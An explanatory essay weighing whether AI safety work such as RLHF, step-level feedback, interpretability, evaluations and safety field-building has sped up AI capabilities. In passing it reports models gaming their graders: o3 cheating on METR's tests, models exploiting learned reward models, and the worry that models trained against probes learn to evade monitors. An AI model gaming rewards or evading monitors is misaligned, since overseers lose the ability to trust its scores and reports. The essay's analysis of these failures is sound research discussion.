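Habryka argued that RLHF wasn't inevitable. More than two years passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and he said that Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up its own RLHF pipeline. He didn't count Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI.

DeepMind used RLHF to train a chatbot called Sparrow, which it described in September 2022. But Irving, who co-wrote the Sparrow paper, had come from OpenAI, and DeepMind researchers had co-written the 2017 paper. So Sparrow doesn't meet Habryka's challenge to find a team that came to RLHF independently of Christiano and his colleagues. Google's chatbots Meena and LaMDA show that other people wanted to build conversational AI, though Schulman remembered these chatbots as more suited to entertainment than to work such as rewriting code.

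The basic idea was older than any of these projects. Christiano and colleagues cite a long line of research on learning from human ratings and rankings, and say that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work from 2012 and 2014. They were the first to get it to work with deep learning on much harder tasks, though someone else could have done so.

Schulman was the person most likely to have applied RLHF to language models if others had not. He led the reinforcement learning team that developed ChatGPT, and InstructGPT used a training algorithm that he had helped invent. Christiano thought that even if RLHF had not existed, Schulman would have turned to language models after GPT-3 and then found RLHF or something equally good. Schulman told Patel that GPT-3 made him change his team's direction, which supports the first part of Christiano's claim. Habryka replied to Christiano that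 Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if people had argued forcefully that it would help AI companies make money. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

It seems likely that someone would have used reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful within a few years of GPT-3. But no independent pipeline existed by late 2022, which is good evidence against the stronger claim that it would have happened at the same time. Even a one-year delay would matter to a company trying to be first.

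Another commenter argued that the safety researchers either achieved nothing, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or are to blame for the speed-up. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, and in a different way, has value even if it is inevitable. That alone doesn't settle the matter, because doing something sooner can also do harm. But he added that his team did the work before it was commercially important, and that companies would have done it once it was. If so, the early work gave safety researchers a head start without giving companies much of one.

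### Why start with the basic fix?

Christiano's case for the head start is that researchers can't get far with hard alignment problems until they have dealt with the basic ones. Suppose someone wants to study models that deceive their human graders before anyone has trained a language model on human grades. The problem is still speculative, and other researchers can point to plenty of ordinary failures that seem more urgent. Once RLHF works, researchers can see which failures remain and test their ideas about them.

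RLHF is also part of more ambitious proposals. In debate, a model still has to learn from a judge's decisions, and when AI assistants help people evaluate other AI systems, developers still need a way to train on those evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues also gave RLHF's role in such proposals as a reason for their work, while admitting that it didn't directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems. Christiano added that getting an idea to work in practice teaches engineering skills that purely theoretical research does not. He didn't think all progress on RLHF was progress on alignment, and wanted each project to explain which important failure it would help with.

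A common objection is that RLHF hides problems by training models not to do anything that looks bad. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes some failures easier to study, such as models misleading their overseers. He also thought that without RLHF, people would use cruder fixes rather than look for deeper ones. The Pong player is a small example in his favour, since nobody could watch a program exploit a learned reward until someone had built a learned reward.

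Christiano gave the best argument that the head start was worth less than he had hoped. Most of the research meant to follow RLHF didn't work well on GPT-3. He had underestimated, by a factor of about 100, how large models would need to be for debate and similar methods to become interesting. Researchers could therefore have waited for companies to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on problems they could study with small models.

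### Would holding back have led to a bigger jump later?

Christiano also thought that avoiding RLHF would have gained less time than it seemed. If models are more capable than they appear, investors and governments underestimate them, and progress is slower for a while. When people discover the mistake, they can spend heavily on chips and methods that have improved in the meantime. This unused potential is often called an overhang.

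Suppose, for example, that with RLHF a surge of investment begins now and dangerous AI arrives in five years. Without RLHF, the surge begins a year later, but better chips and methods shorten the time from surge to dangerous AI to four years and four months. Delaying the investment by a year therefore delays dangerous AI by only four months. It also gives researchers eight months less between the start of the surge and the arrival of dangerous AI, the period when Christiano expects most of the effective safety work to happen.

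One reader asked whether it would be better if everyone then decided not to rush. It would, and an overhang does little harm if governments use the quiet period to prepare. But governments have the least reason to prepare during a quiet period, because the technology doesn't look urgent. Christiano compared holding back RLHF to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new taxes.

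Christiano's argument depends on how much of the lost time companies could make up. If they were short of something that money can't quickly buy, such as skilled researchers or new chip factories, a year's delay would remain close to a year. He claimed only that the later acceleration would cancel most of the benefit of delay. His argument also requires the early surge to use up some of the potential for later growth. Spending on AI has kept rising steeply since ChatGPT, so there is no sign that the potential ran out, but nobody can observe how steeply spending would have risen after a later start.

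The overhang argument is also in tension with his defence of early work. If most effective safety research happens when models are close to being dangerous, research on the weak models of 2017 needs a special justification. He argues that later work builds on it, but his mistake about model size weakens that claim.

### What reasoning models changed

The argument in 2023 was about chatbots. Since late 2024, companies have made large gains by rewarding models for results that a program can check, such as the right answer to a maths problem or code that passes its tests. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before they answer, came from this kind of training. (Some safety researchers had tried rewarding the steps of a model's reasoning, which is a separate case.)

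This is a possible harm that neither man's estimate included, and it would support Habryka's side. Schulman told Patel that the instruction-following work was OpenAI's flagship reinforcement learning effort in 2022. The people who did it learned how to run reinforcement learning on large language models and built the software for it. If that experience brought reasoning models even a few months earlier, RLHF may have sped up AI more this way than through ChatGPT's popularity. The experience would then also have raised general capabilities, which RLHF in its 2022 form hardly did.

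But reasoning models also support Christiano's view that the work was bound to happen. A program that checks a sum doesn't need a reward model or human comparisons, and researchers were using automatic scores to train game-playing programs before 2017. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of its reasoning model, without any human preference data. Companies had strong commercial reasons to try training on automatic scores once their language models could solve some of the problems by luck. RLHF may have made that easier, but someone would probably have thought of it anyway.

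Reasoning models also made some of the failures Christiano wanted to study much more common. For example, o3 cheated on METR's tests and showed reward-seeking. Researchers could study these failures with tools and experience that began with RLHF. Developers still need human or AI judgement for work that no program can check, and no one has solved the problem Christiano started with in 2017, which is how to judge work that is too difficult for the judges.

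## What other safety research has made models more capable?

People suspect other safety research of speeding AI up too. Schmied (2026) notes in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* that people used to raise this worry about RLHF and now raise it about interpretability and evaluations. The worry also applies to better feedback on a model's reasoning and to attempts to stop models from gaming their graders. Researchers have measured a gain in ability in some of these cases, but in others there is little more than a plausible story.

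### Feedback on each step of reasoning

A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem by bad reasoning. Outcome supervision rewards only the answer, so it rewards the bad reasoning too. Process supervision rewards each step instead. Its appeal for safety is that the model learns to reason in ways people have approved and can follow. Ought, a non-profit laboratory, argued for process supervision in 2022. DeepMind tried it on primary-school maths the same year and found that the two methods got about the same number of answers right, though process supervision needed less data.

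Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more feedback. People marked individual steps in model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, which gave about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A reward model learned to predict the labels. It scored a whole solution by the chance that every step was right,

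$$\text{score} = \prod_i p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted chance that step $i$ is correct. Ten steps at 98 per cent each give a score of 82 per cent. If one of the ten drops to 30 per cent, the score falls to 25 per cent. For each problem, a model based on GPT-4 wrote many solutions and the reward model picked the best.

With this help the system solved 78.2 per cent of 500 problems from MATH, a set of difficult school competition problems. On 234 questions from exams too recent for the model to have seen, the process-trained reward model picked a correct solution 72.9 per cent of the time, against 63.8 per cent for the outcome-trained one and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had learned from different data, so the team ran a smaller comparison in which only the kind of feedback differed. Process supervision also did better there, whatever the amount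 of data.

Lightman and colleagues called this a negative alignment tax and hoped it would encourage developers to adopt the method. This is also a clear capabilities externality, because reasoning counts as a general capability even on Hendrycks's narrower definition. But the experiment only improved the choice between solutions, because the researchers deliberately didn't use the reward model to train the model that wrote them.

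DeepSeek tried step-level rewards early in the development of R1 but gave up on them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts several reasons from R1's report. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to check for correctness, and a learned reward for steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking". R1 instead learned to reason mainly from automatic checks on its final answers, the kind of feedback that process supervision was meant to improve on. OpenAI has published little about how it trained o1, so step-level feedback may have mattered more for that model.

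Other researchers kept the idea but found cheaper ways to label steps. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how projects such as Math-Shepherd replace human labellers by having a model finish a solution many times from a given step. If most attempts reach the right answer, they count the step as good. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, covers several methods in this family, including one that needs no step labels. These methods may well improve reasoning, but they lose much of the original safety benefit because they treat a step as good if it tends to lead to the right answer, whether or not a person would approve of it.

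Someone would probably have tried step-level feedback just to improve maths scores. OpenAI researchers had already trained models in 2021 to check final answers, and finding where a solution goes wrong is a natural extension of that. The researchers who tried it first, at Ought, DeepMind and OpenAI, did give safety as a reason, though.

### Feedback from AI raters

Human judgements are expensive, and people may struggle to judge models that know more than they do. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic therefore had a model do much of the judging. They wrote a list of about ten principles. An assistant answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers against a principle and rewrote them. They then trained a model to imitate the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices replaced human judgements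 of harm, but not of helpfulness, in training the reward model.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human judgements of harm. The new models were also less evasive than Anthropic's earlier assistant, which had learned to dodge sensitive questions because raters rewarded it. So the method reduced an alignment tax, but Bai and colleagues weren't trying to make the model reason better.

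The method could still help capabilities, because a company can write principles about anything it wants more of, such as clear explanations, and generate as many judgements as its computing power allows. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar use of "the constitutional AI approach", with the model's own votes as feedback, on tasks where no program can check the answer. DeepSeek says this significantly improved results in subjective evaluations, and considers this kind of feedback extremely important for helping language models improve themselves.

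This is a documented case of a developer using a competitor's safety research for free. That research probably did little for R1's mathematics, though, because R1 started from V3's base model, which hadn't been through this stage of training.

Christiano had thought since about 2016 that training on AI feedback might be the easiest path to safety, so alignment researchers had a long head start. But once models could judge text fairly well, any company paying for tens of thousands of human comparisons had a reason to try AI feedback.

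### From induction heads to a new architecture

Interpretability could raise capabilities by showing engineers what a good model does that a worse one can't. The best-known example began at Anthropic, where Olsson and colleagues studied how language models pick up patterns from their prompts. They described small components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs".

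Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which use attention to compare each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models instead keep a running summary, and their computation grows only a little faster than the length, but they were worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo investigated why. They used two artificial tasks that required a model to recall what followed a special token, as an induction head does, and to recall which value went with which key.

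| Model | Induction task (% correct) | Key-and-value task (% correct) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If $p_i$ is the probability that it gave to the $i$-th token of a text with $N$ tokens,

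$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The older state space models failed at recalling earlier tokens and comparing them, so Fu and colleagues designed a layer, H3, to do both. One part stores recent tokens, another keeps information for the rest of the text, and multiplying their outputs lets the model compare tokens. A hybrid of H3 with two attention layers reached a perplexity of 19.6, better than the transformer's. Larger hybrids, up to 2.7 billion parameters, also had better perplexity than transformers of the same size and could generate text 2.4 times as fast.

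So research on induction heads helped produce a more capable kind of model, but it doesn't deserve all the credit. The key-and-value task came from earlier work, the speed comes from the way state space models process text, and these researchers were already trying to close a gap that was well known in their field. They probably would have kept trying without Anthropic's paper, although they learned from it where to look.

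*Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a review of state space models, credits H3 with being the first to close most of the gap between these models and attention. It places H3 in the line of work that led to the better-known Mamba, and traces some of the later high-speed code to the H3 project. Nvidia and IBM have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. However, the high-speed code did not come from interpretability research, and Mamba's main advance was selecting what to remember based on the content, which H3 couldn't do.

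In his 2023 argument with Christiano, Hendrycks said he couldn't name a state-of-the-art model whose gains in accuracy came from interpretability, and called it "a reliably beneficial research area". Another participant pointed to H3 as a sign that such gains might come. H3 doesn't contradict Hendrycks's statement, because the H3 hybrids beat transformers of their own size but were far smaller than the leading models of the time. Christiano thought that capabilities researchers already have plenty of clever ideas and usually gain more by spending the money on a bigger model.

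Influence can also be too diffuse to trace. One LessWrong commenter compared the work of Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of interpretability, to a good linear algebra textbook, saying it has surely improved other people's research but nobody can point to the result. This may be true, but it's hard to see what evidence would count against it. Interpretability's benefits to alignment are similarly hard to trace. If it has been too weak to improve capabilities much, it may not have improved alignment much either.

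### Using interpretability in training

By 2026 some researchers were using interpretability to train models as well as to study them. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trains small detectors called probes on a model's internal activity. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), its researchers used probes to spot likely hallucinations (invented facts) and to reward a model for retracting or correcting them.

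The full system cut hallucinations by 58 per cent, but only 10 points of this came from the model hallucinating less in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, and 13 from corrections that fixed the error. Goodfire reports no side effects on the model's other behaviour.

This weakens the claim that interpretability has no practical use in training. It doesn't overturn what Hendrycks said, since a model that retracts invented facts hasn't become better at reasoning, and the experiment didn't produce a leading model. It clearly counts as a capability gain on Christiano's broader definition, because customers want fewer invented facts. Investors seem to expect more results like this. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's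 larger aim, which it calls intentional design, is to control what models learn instead of relying on expensive training runs with unpredictable results. If this works, it will be useful for much more than making models honest.

Some safety researchers instead object that a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it. Goodfire's design reduces this risk, because the probes that give the reward read the original model's internal activity, which training doesn't change. Goodfire also found that it could still use the probes as monitors after training. It is unclear whether this would hold for a more capable model under much heavier training.

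### Tests that become targets

An evaluation can make models more capable only indirectly, if developers train towards a published test or investors read rising scores as a reason to put in more money. The usual example is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Many of the tasks involve software or AI research, so a developer who trained for a long time horizon would be training for some of the abilities that safety researchers worry about most.

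METR first published the chart in March 2025. Sequoia's *2026*, an essay on the venture capital firm's website, calls agents' performance on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on" and cites METR's trend as evidence. Assuming a constant doubling time of seven months, the essay predicts that agents will reliably do a day's work by 2028 and a century's work by 2037. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

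Critics on LessWrong think METR's leaders underestimate how much the organisation speeds up AI progress. One of them, who had written a task for METR's tests, compared METR's chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Chip companies came to treat Moore's law as a schedule, and invested to keep up with it because they expected their competitors to do the same.

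A METR researcher, speaking personally, replied that AI companies already believed that AI could soon improve itself and were openly aiming for this, but the public didn't know. On this view, outsiders mostly learn from the chart what insiders already think, which helps governments prepare. The researcher said that if the chart's main effect were to increase investment in self-improving AI, companies would be asking METR how to make their models better agents, customers would choose models by time horizon, and companies would promise a 16-hour horizon by a certain quarter in their roadmaps. METR had also tried to limit competition by keeping many tasks private, publishing no leaderboard and not colouring the chart by company.

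The missing roadmaps are reasonable evidence that developers don't treat the chart as a schedule, although companies could have private targets. We can infer less from them about investors. Sequoia's essay shows that investors saw the chart, but Sequoia might have invested just as much because of other benchmarks and the sales of coding assistants. An employee of an AI company wrote in the same discussion that companies care about long tasks, but for reasons unrelated to METR.

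Christiano made the general case for publishing in 2023, when METR was still part of his organisation. He argued that the people pushing hardest on capabilities learn least from such reports, because they use the models every day, while governments and the public learn most. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing such information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from the acceleration. The argument is stronger than the estimate, and it is more convincing when the outsiders who pay attention are officials than when they are venture capitalists.

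Investors may also read too much into the measurements. METR (2026) warns that its tasks are tidier than most real work, and that different conventions for timing people could change a time horizon by a factor of more than 1.25. At a doubling time of seven months, that is over two months of progress. The November 2026 update added tasks that need judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Tasks that need judgement make poor training targets, at least for now, because people have to score the results.

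Evaluators can also learn things that would directly help a company's competitors. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR spent about 11 weeks in late 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions limit how much the assessment helps competitors, but they also prevent the public from checking the findings. The estimate came out shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and it could both alarm regulators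 and attract investors.

### Stopping models from gaming their graders

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Safety researchers worry that a model that learns to fool its grader will also fool people, and o3's reward-seeking gives that worry some support. Developers have a more ordinary reason to object, since they are paying for computing power to teach a model to cheat.

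Suppose a coding agent solves 60 of 100 tasks properly and cheats on another 20. A grader that misses the cheating gives it a score of 80. If the developer fixes the grader, the score drops to 60, although the agent is no worse. Further training can now reward only real solutions, and the agent might go on to solve 70. Fixing the grader can therefore look like a loss of capability on a benchmark while making the agent more useful.

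Several experiments show that reward hacking can make models less capable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's model could learn to exploit a reward model for helpfulness, and that this can worsen its performance on complex reasoning. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), an agent was trained using a reward model that scored each action. The reward kept rising, but the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. The paper suggests that the reward model had been trained on too few practice runs, or that the agent's behaviour had drifted too far from what the reward model was trained to score.

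*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) tested a possible remedy. Language models trained on step-level rewards sometimes learned to give empty or nonsensical answers that the reward model scored highly. This happened much later with a reward model trained without human labels than with one trained on them. To find out why, the researchers took PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues had released for alignment research, and replaced its human labels with labels from the unsupervised reward model. Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, no longer hacked the reward in this crude way when it was trained with a reward model that had learned from the new labels. The labels therefore seem to have mattered more than the training method.

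Delaying reward hacking lets a developer train for longer before the results get worse, so research on it is dual-use. But companies would do much of this research anyway. DeepSeek treated reward hacking as an obstacle to building a better model, and any company that trains agents by reinforcement learning will run into it. Safety researchers probably don't speed up capabilities much by helping to fix failures that customers notice. They can improve safety more by working on models that behave well only because they expect a grader to approve, since such a model may satisfy customers for a long time.

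### How strong is the evidence in each case?

The table ranks the cases by the strength of the evidence for a gain in capability or usefulness, so a small gain can rank high if it is well documented. A large effect on investment could be almost impossible to document.

| Safety work | Best evidence of a gain | Who else was likely to do it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on reasoning steps | 72.9% against 63.8% on new exam questions, plus a controlled comparison | Anyone seeking better maths scores | Strong for choosing between answers, weak for later reasoning models |
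| Research on induction heads | H3 nearly matched a transformer, and a hybrid beat it | Researchers already improving state space models | Good for small models, but only part of the credit goes to interpretability |
| Reducing reward hacking | Real performance fell while the learned reward rose | Any company training agents | Good that hacking does damage, weak that safety researchers sped up the fixes |
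| Probes as training rewards | 58% fewer hallucinations with the full system | Companies selling reliable models | Good for usefulness, weak for general capabilities |
| AI feedback | DeepSeek reported better subjective evaluations | Any company short of human raters | Moderate for usefulness, weak for reasoning |
| Public evaluations | Sequoia cited METR's trend as a reason to bet on agents | Other testers and the companies themselves | Weak, since nobody has measured how much money or effort it moved |

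## Did people worried about AI speed it up by founding AI companies?

Christiano doubted that safety researchers had sped AI up much by accident. If people in the field had sped it up much, he thought they had done so almost entirely by showing sooner that bigger models were worth the money, especially when OpenAI trained GPT-3. He saw this as the work of people who cared about safety but deliberately did something they expected to be a big advance in capabilities, rather than as a by-product of safety research. He called such efforts "much more plausible as a source of acceleration".

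If he is right, who founded, funded and staffed the AI companies matters more than which safety techniques ended up in products.

### Who founded and funded the companies?

A New York Times history of the three best-known AI companies, summarised in Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic*, describes how the people most afraid of AI decided they should build it. This account fits Anthropic much better than DeepMind.

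Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, said in a 2011 LessWrong interview that AI was his number one risk for the century. He and Demis Hassabis met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who has since given a lot of money to safety research, also invested early. But Hassabis mainly wanted to build general intelligence and use it for science. People worried about AI gave DeepMind introductions and some money, but far more money came from Google, which bought the company in 2014.

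Fear of AI played a larger part in the founding of OpenAI. Altman wrote in early 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he founded the company with Elon Musk and others that December. But Musk also wanted a rival to Google, and some people in the safety community thought at the time that the founders understood the risks poorly. *Are Google, OpenAI, etc. aware of the risk?*, an online explainer, therefore oversimplifies when it says that OpenAI's specific purpose was to counter the risks of superintelligence.

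Coefficient Giving granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and got a seat on its board. OpenAI later said that, as a non-profit, it had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The grant was therefore a large part of its donations, but small compared with the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019.

Anthropic is the clearest case. Its founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020, largely over safety, and argued that safety research needed frontier models. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, then a major donor to work on AI risk, led the second, which raised $580 million. Google and Amazon invested billions later, but by then Anthropic already had a competitive model.

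Some critics regard the companies' talk of extinction as a publicity stunt. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that this view was "demonstrably false" because the concern is decades old and predates both OpenAI and Anthropic (openparliament.ca). He thought the companies' leaders were scared of what they were building but generally didn't believe anyone could stop the race.

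### The decision to train GPT-3

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI when it trained GPT-3. He was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), one of the field's best-known papers, and had worked with Christiano on RLHF. Six of the 31 people who wrote the GPT-3 paper later co-founded Anthropic, including Amodei and the lead author, Tom Brown. Neuron Makers, an online account of Anthropic's origins, describes the group that left OpenAI as "a functioning organization".

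Amodei has since said that one reason for building larger language models was that the small ones weren't capable enough for RLHF. This blurs Christiano's distinction a little, because the researchers knew they were advancing capabilities but also wanted to do safety research that they thought required more capable models.

The case for a real acceleration seems stronger for GPT-3 than for RLHF. Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion parameters in February 2020, and three months later OpenAI described GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Other organisations took about a year to match that size, even though OpenAI had shown them that it was worth doing and published a good deal about how. Without that example, they would probably have taken longer.

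A year's lead in model size doesn't mean that powerful AI will arrive a year sooner, because latecomers could have bought better chips and caught up quickly. GPT-3 also relied on work by people with no particular connection to AI safety, including the Google researchers who invented the transformer in 2017 and the Nvidia engineers who made the chips.

### Does this count as safety research?

catubc's third claim was that safety *research* speeds up capabilities. Founding a company isn't research, and training GPT-3 was capabilities research, whatever the people who did it hoped to learn about safety. If everyone had stopped studying alignment in 2015, Musk and Altman would still have had their reasons to start OpenAI. The founding of the companies is therefore poor evidence for the third claim as catubc stated it.

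*What just happened?*, a post about the last decade of alignment research, takes the opposite view. It argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing capabilities, and that this made the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lose most of its meaning. It says a "pragmatic" approach to alignment helped all three companies push towards AGI "under the banner of safety".

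A safety programme gives a company a reason to build the strongest model it can, and it attracts employees who might otherwise refuse to work there. How much this matters depends on whether the companies would have built such models anyway. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the training programme MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that "all safety work is capabilities work", but also that the companies obviously build frontier models mainly to make money. The host, Nathan Labenz, disagreed about the motive, at least for OpenAI, and thought its aim of outperforming human workers was ideological. If Kidd is right about the motive, the companies would probably have built the models without a safety argument, though they might have found it harder to hire some of their best researchers.

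### Should the safety movement answer for the companies?

People on LessWrong have argued about this in discussions of how fast the safety field should grow. One commenter thought that safety researchers have little effect on capabilities because they are such a small share of the people working on AI. Another replied that this might have been plausible before Anthropic existed, and much more so before OpenAI did, but that these two companies account for a huge share of the decade's progress and are closely tied to the safety community. If helping to create them counts as capabilities work, the second commenter argued, then the community did "a very significant fraction" of all such work.

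The first commenter's explanation was that most machine-learning researchers in the 2010s didn't take AGI seriously, but people worried about AI risk did, so they made up a large part of the few willing to build it. Now that the idea of AGI is widespread, one more person joining the field should speed up progress much less.

The commenter replied that many of the newcomers talk about AGI only because it has become respectable, and that the people who speed AI up are those who think for themselves about what comes next, many of whom come from the safety community. The commenter's example was Anthropic, whose staff took self-improving AI more seriously than their competitors did, and which caught up from far behind. Schmied also wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic had taken the lead. But Anthropic's founders started before ChatGPT, when few others were trying. Their success shows that a small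 group with unusual beliefs could make a big difference then. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of somebody joining the field in 2026, when the companies have plenty of money and applicants.

A second argument began in the comments on Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, on a team that gave over $150 million in 2025 to bring people into work on global catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. "Capacity-building" covers university groups, courses, fellowships and conferences. One commenter wrote that if capacity-building is blamed for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, it has probably done far more harm than good so far.

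Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. He answered that anyone who counts the costs that broadly has to count the benefits just as broadly. The same movement spent years warning about AI, mostly for altruistic reasons, and people now turn to it when they want to know what to do. He thought this might outweigh the harm from the acceleration. Another participant agreed, and added that a world without the movement would not have gained much time and would be facing the risks "more blindly".

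Habryka's rule is fair if the question is whether the whole movement has been good for the world. It is less useful to anyone deciding what to do next, because warnings about AI don't have to lead to new AI companies. Nick Bostrom could have written *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that persuaded many people to worry about AI, without anybody founding OpenAI. It is hard, though, to imagine Anthropic without the warnings. The companies may also have made the warnings more credible. Campaigners often point out that the heads of leading AI companies admit the danger, and they couldn't say this if the companies were run by people who had never thought about it.

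Habryka himself separated good capacity-building from bad by asking, as a rough test, whether a programme mostly sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or to places that reward them for helping others understand what is going on. Bergal also recommends judging individual programmes and the particular people they affect. This at least suggests checking where people went, which one can look up.

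### Where do the trainees go?

The field grew from a few dozen full-time workers in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025, according to *Building the field of AI safety*. Programmes seem to have contributed a lot to this growth. When Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people in 2023, 60 per cent named something its team funded among the four biggest influences on their careers. University groups were named most often, by 25 per cent, followed by the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, by 20 per cent. Bergal warns that some respondents came from organisations that do this kind of work, and that all of them knew Coefficient Giving was running the survey.

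If the programmes get credit for alumni who work on safety, they also share responsibility for those who work on capabilities. Several sources give some idea of how many do. MATS surveyed its early alumni in 2024. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked up 647 people from nine fellowships, including MATS, on LinkedIn. A commenter under Bergal's post, evidently from MATS's staff, said that eight alumni had safety jobs for every one with a capabilities job.

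| Data | People | Share in capabilities | Who counts |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| MATS survey | 72 | 1.4% | Those who described their work as AI capabilities |
| Same survey with two late replies | 74 | 4.1% | The same |
| Clay | 647 | 4.5% | Staff of frontier companies outside explicit safety teams |
| MATS career data | Not given | 11% | Capabilities jobs as a share of safety and capabilities jobs together |

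MATS considers the 4.1 per cent misleading, because it adds late replies from people in capabilities but not from anybody else. A bigger problem with the survey's low figures is that only 46 per cent of alumni replied. Someone who has left safety for a better-paid job may well ignore a questionnaire from a safety programme. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a later survey, warns of this kind of bias. Clay didn't depend on replies, but covered only a third to a half of all alumni and judged their jobs quickly by eye. About 80 per cent of those covered seemed to be working in AI safety.

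The categories are rough too. Of the three people in the MATS survey who chose "capabilities", one worked on Anthropic's pretraining team, which clearly fits, but another was working on startups meant to improve safety. Some of Clay's 4.5 per cent may work on policy or security. In the other direction, a safety job at an AI company can help it release a stronger model sooner, and none of these figures include that effect.

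Some people take capabilities jobs on the movement's advice. In a reply to *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, 80,000 Hours said that working at an AI company can be the best step for some of its readers "even in non-safety roles", and that this was why it advertised such jobs.

### How many would be too many?

Suppose that a programme sends $n$ people into safety for each one it sends into capabilities, and that one safety researcher does as much good as $k$ capabilities researchers do harm. The programme does more good than harm if

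$$nk > 1.$$

With eight people in safety for each one in capabilities, the programme breaks even if a safety researcher does an eighth as much good as a capabilities researcher does harm. MATS estimated in 2023 that $k$ was between 5 and 10, because far fewer people work on safety and many capabilities researchers do "pointless stuff like image generation". The commenter from MATS now puts it closer to 100. These are guesses by people with a stake in the answer, but the programme would still do more good than harm even if they were far too high.

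The effect of training programmes also depends on what the trainees would have done otherwise. MATS argued that most of its scholars would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical one was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics. If such a person ends up in capabilities, the programme has changed little. It bears more responsibility if it recruits someone who would otherwise have worked outside AI. Neel Nanda, for example, nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street, but went into safety and now does interpretability research at Google DeepMind. An equally able recruit who moved on to pretraining would be a real addition to capabilities.

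The calculation's main weakness is that $k$ describes typical researchers, not the few people who founded OpenAI or decided to train GPT-3. A programme could have an excellent ratio and still do great harm if one of its alumni started another company like Anthropic. MATS reports that around 10 per cent of its alumni have co-founded AI safety startups. One of these startups is Apollo Research, whose chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, says it almost certainly wouldn't exist without MATS. Apollo doesn't build frontier models. But Anthropic's founders also saw their company as a safety company, so a funder can't tell from the number of safety startups which of them will speed up AI.

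## How large is the speed-up compared with the gain in safety?

Most safety researchers write papers, build tests and train small models, rather than start companies or decide how large the next model should be. Some of their work also advances capabilities. Several people have tried to estimate, with rough numbers, whether this outweighs the research's benefit to safety.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued in a reply to catubc that with ten times as many people working on capabilities as on safety, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed capabilities up by less than 10 per cent. He added that halting publication could halve progress on safety.

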